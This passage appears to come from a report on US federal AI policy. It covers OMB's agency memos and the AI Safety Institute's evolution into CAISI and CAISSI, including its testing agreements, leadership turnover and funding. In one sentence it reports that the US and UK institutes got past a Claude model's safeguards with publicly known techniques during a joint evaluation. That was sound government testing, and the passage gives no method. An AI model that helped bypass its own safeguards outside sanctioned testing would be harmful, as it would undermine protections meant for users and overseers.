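A compliance plan describes how an agency will follow the memo. Under Vought, agencies publish their waivers in separate summaries, which were due in April 2026, about six months after the plans. Agencies may withhold information from those summaries if law or government-wide policy requires it. An agency could therefore have granted a waiver, reported it to OMB within 30 days and left it out of its plan without breaking any rule.

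There may really have been few waivers at that point. Agencies still had months to document their safeguards, and a pilot of limited scale and duration does not need a waiver if the chief AI officer certifies it. Many of the 2025 uses had not gone beyond a pilot, although not all of those would qualify for the exemption or be high-impact.

The agencies' own declarations would be better evidence. An agency with no active waivers has to say so publicly, as it also had to under M-24-10. If a declaration is missing, the agency could have undisclosed waivers, or it could have none and have failed to post the page. OMB should know which, since agencies report every waiver to it.

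### Agency adoption in autumn 2026

By September 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had a staff chatbot, more than 70 AI uses listed in the health department's 2025 inventory, and commercial AI tools that the department had bought at a deep discount. Alder reported that Patrick Newbold, the agency's chief information officer, was skeptical of usage figures because they could not show whether the technology was improving anything for the people CMS serves.

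CMS tracks its results through an internal forum called Tech Pulse, modeled on one at the Social Security Administration. Newbold's example, using several cloud providers by the end of the fiscal year, is a goal for the technology office and not a direct measure of patient care. The discounts the General Services Administration had negotiated were due to end soon, and Newbold said AI companies had provided little information about long-term prices. He wanted to control use of the tools so that costs "don't spiral".

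Cost was less of an issue in Alder's October story on OPM's workforce data chatbot, which the agency built in about three months and updates twice a month. Adam Starr, its chief information officer, invited the public to "try to break it" and told Alder he was watching which questions it failed to answer. This approach suits a tool that reports statistics and makes no decisions about people. The chatbot is almost certainly not high-impact, so M-25-21 would not require an impact assessment before its release. OPM plans to connect it to the administration's America.gov chatbot, where errors could reach many more people.

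*Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (Alder, 2026) covers the companies' side of the market. Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's new head of public-sector business, announced on September 9 that agencies could use the company's latest model through its government product. Anthropic was in a legal battle with the Pentagon over its restrictions on how customers use its models, and the government had briefly applied export controls to two of them. Alder opened the story with the Pentagon dispute and noted that other parts of government were friendlier to the company.

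Carlson told the audience that some organizations were "not yet prepared to have the full capabilities" and recommended gradual adoption with training. Her company has an interest in selling both, but the advice fits what agencies had written about their lack of skilled staff. She also said the company's Mythos and Opus models would be available in classified settings. M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, so other policies would govern much of that work.

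For civilian agencies, M-25-21 was still in use in late August 2026, when OPM based its hiring advice on the memo's high-impact category. It probably remains in force. It has no general expiry date, although the council of chief AI officers that it created lapses in April 2030 unless OMB extends it. Its schedule of compliance plans runs until 2036, but that is little assurance that the memo will last that long, because M-24-10 had the same schedule and lasted just over a year.

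## Testing AI models: the AI Safety Institute and its successor

The AI Safety Institute's job is to test the most powerful models that private companies build, whereas OMB's memos cover the AI that agencies use. The Biden administration set up the institute after Executive Order 14110 inside NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

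The institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. If the results are alarming, its staff can warn the company and other agencies but cannot block the release. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compares this with car safety. Federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national safety standards. The institute has never had an equivalent role in setting standards.

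### Asking the public how to test

Alder's *NIST seeks public input on its AI executive order requirements*, published by FedScoop in December 2023, covered some of the early work. Biden's order required NIST to write guidance on evaluating AI models' capabilities and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. NIST also had to report on ways to reduce synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, and plan for international standards. The agency gave the public about six weeks to comment.

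Respondents to the request could choose which topics to address (NIST, 2023). NIST was separately working on how to help agencies apply the risk safeguards that OMB was drafting.

Alder's short, procedural story shows how early model testing was in its development. There was no settled way to test a model for dangerous abilities, so NIST asked outsiders, including the companies whose models it hoped to evaluate, how to do it.

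### The first agreements

In August 2024, Alder reported in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* that the two companies had signed memorandums of understanding with the institute. The institute would get access to their major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies to evaluate the models and reduce risks.

Sixteen companies, including these two, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. Alder explained that the new agreements went further because they allowed the government to review models. Government scientists with access can run their own tests, and may find something the company missed, instead of relying on what the company chooses to say about its own testing. How much they find probably depends on how long they have before the release, and Alder's story does not mention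 a minimum period.

The institute also planned to work on feedback to the companies with its British counterpart, with which it already had an agreement. Anthropic had let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and the UK institute had shared its results with the US institute.

In November 2024 the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of the same model. In the UK institute's tests, the new Claude had a 36% success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, compared with 29% for the best comparison model. The US institute used a different set of challenges, of which Claude solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best comparison model's 35%. Claude averaged 57% on AI development tasks, compared with 48% for the best comparison model. Both institutes also got around the model's built-in safeguards with publicly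 known techniques.

Later models have scored far higher, but the two cybersecurity results illustrate the difficulty that NIST had asked the public about. The same model scored higher than its rivals on one set of tasks and slightly lower on another, so a single score can mislead anyone who doesn't know what the test contained.

### Scale AI as an outside tester

In February 2025 the institute chose Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf. This was a way to have more models tested without the institute doing all the work. Alder reported in FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* that Scale's research arm and the institute would write the test criteria together, covering areas such as math, reasoning and coding. A developer could have a model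 tested once and then choose whether to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world.

Smaller developers stood to gain the most, since the institute's voluntary testing had so far involved only large companies. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to spend time and money on their own testing facilities and still fall short of demand. This seems right, but a developer with an embarrassing result could keep it private. Scale also sells services to AI companies, so it could have ended up evaluating its own customers' models.

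Alder disclosed that Scale had shared its press release with FedScoop before the announcement. Trade reporters often accept material early because it gives them time to write, though it also gives the company some control over when a story appears. Alder's story relied heavily on the release. She quoted only Scale's director of research, and the story included no comment from anyone outside the arrangement. It did include useful context about the institute's earlier tests and Scale's previous work for the Defense Department.

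It didn't mention that Kelly, the institute's director, had left five days earlier. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) noted that her exit left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain.

### Cuts and a new name

In the following weeks, NIST staff feared that the mass dismissals of probationary employees would cost the agency about 500 people. The institute was only a year old, so it probably had many recent hires. Confirmed dismissals at NIST totaled 73, but that figure covers the whole agency and doesn't show how many of those people worked on AI.

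The institute kept operating under a new name. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name.

Lutnick complained in his statement that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd because the institute had no power to regulate. A week earlier, he had sounded friendlier to its work. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he told an awards ceremony there was a need for a place where people could ask "Is this a safe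 model?", and added that the government would not regulate AI.

### Was it "more or less the same"?

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the new name signaled a shift away from safety and toward rapid development. But it relied on the tasks listed in the press release, rather than Lutnick's language, to conclude that the body's primary role appeared to be "more or less the same". The center would still evaluate models, write security guidance and make voluntary agreements with companies. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also saw continuity, and wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the group welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

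Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the institute changed significantly early in Trump's term, and that people expected it to shift from AI safety to AI acceleration.

The official task list gives some support to this second view. FedScoop's summary left out a duty to represent US interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That is lobbying for an industry, which seems to conflict with testing the same industry's products independently. The list also directs the center toward "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and gives a prominent place to checking systems from adversary countries for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still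 carries the list with little change beyond the terminology.

The center's later work, however, was mostly testing. Early in the administration, it worked informally with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could hack or help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to Johnson in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. It also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, most recently DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reported that the center also asked the public how to secure AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

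An agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) connected the center to the agencies in Alder's other stories. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try and buy generative AI tools. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* reports that the center agreed to support the platform's evaluations. The center's testing could therefore influence which models civil servants use, though it has no authority over what companies release to the public.

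FedScoop's phrase described the center's daily work well but its purpose less completely. By 2026, FedScoop was describing the renaming as a pivot away from "safety".

### New agreements and a missing director

In May 2026 the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios reported that these allowed the government to evaluate models before and after release. The center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. The day before the announcement, reports emerged that the White House was considering some form of pre-clearance for new models, which would have given government testing more force than it had ever had.

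The center could not keep a director through this period. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna noted that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director.

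CyberScoop, FedScoop's sister site, covered Fall's exit. Johnson noted that the White House had by then made the center one of its main ways to judge which models had made a leap in cyber or other abilities. The Commerce Department did not tell Johnson why Fall left.

Another weakness is the center's funding of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought it probably needed close to $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, agreed that it could use more. But he seems to have wanted a narrower role for the center than Obernolte did, since he had also said it should focus on the standards work that NIST is "really good at", according to MeriTalk.

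Obernolte wanted Congress to write the center into law. It currently rests on executive decisions, so Lutnick could rename it without a vote, and a later secretary could presumably close it the same way. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House science committee advanced a bill on a federal AI security center in June 2026. Obernolte was also drafting a broader framework with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would put the center into statute and override many state AI laws. Overriding them would be a serious loss to anyone who regards the state laws as the only binding rules on AI developers.

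### The consortium nobody could trace

In 2024, NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium alongside the institute so that companies, universities and other groups could advise on how to measure AI safety. In May 2026, it renamed the consortium too, calling it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and invited new members.

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* shows how little outsiders could learn about the group's first two years. It had grown from about 200 member organizations to about 280, but NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST, a public agency, had gathered these organizations to discuss how to test AI. They may have done useful work in private, but a reporter who followed the subject could not establish what they had done.

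The new plan's six task groups suggest that the name had again changed more than the subject. One group covers risks and impacts, and another covers chemical and biological security. A third covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, although OMB had removed the word "bias" from its rules for agencies a year earlier. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

### The September letter

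By September 2026 the argument had moved to Congress. Alder reported on the ten House members who wanted AI guardrails, including Obernolte and Trahan, who had both been working on such legislation for months. The signers warned that Congress "may not receive another warning shot" and asked House leaders to focus on threats to critical infrastructure and the financial system.

*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives some background that Alder's story lacks. In July, Trahan and Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to disclose risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government. Unlike the center's tests, these duties would be mandatory. Alder's story adds the political context missing from the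 press release, including a Senate investigation, led by Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, into the Hugging Face break-in.

### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, less than two weeks after the letter became public, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same day, he issued an executive order on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI in general. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project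 optimism and police yourselves."

The center then got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials there might alter or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

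Both could happen, which makes publication more important, because outsiders cannot tell whether the White House has softened a test result that nobody releases. Khanna had asked in August about a narrower gap, the end of the center's reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. It was surprising that this reporting ended, because the Trump administration had told the center to examine foreign influence, among other subjects.

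The center had, however, published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. By December 5, 2026, NIST was also listing its practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how far AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027. But guidance on testing does not replace test results, particularly for the American models that companies had agreed to let the center examine.

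The center's role under the accord is also unclear. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but as of the AP's November story the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.
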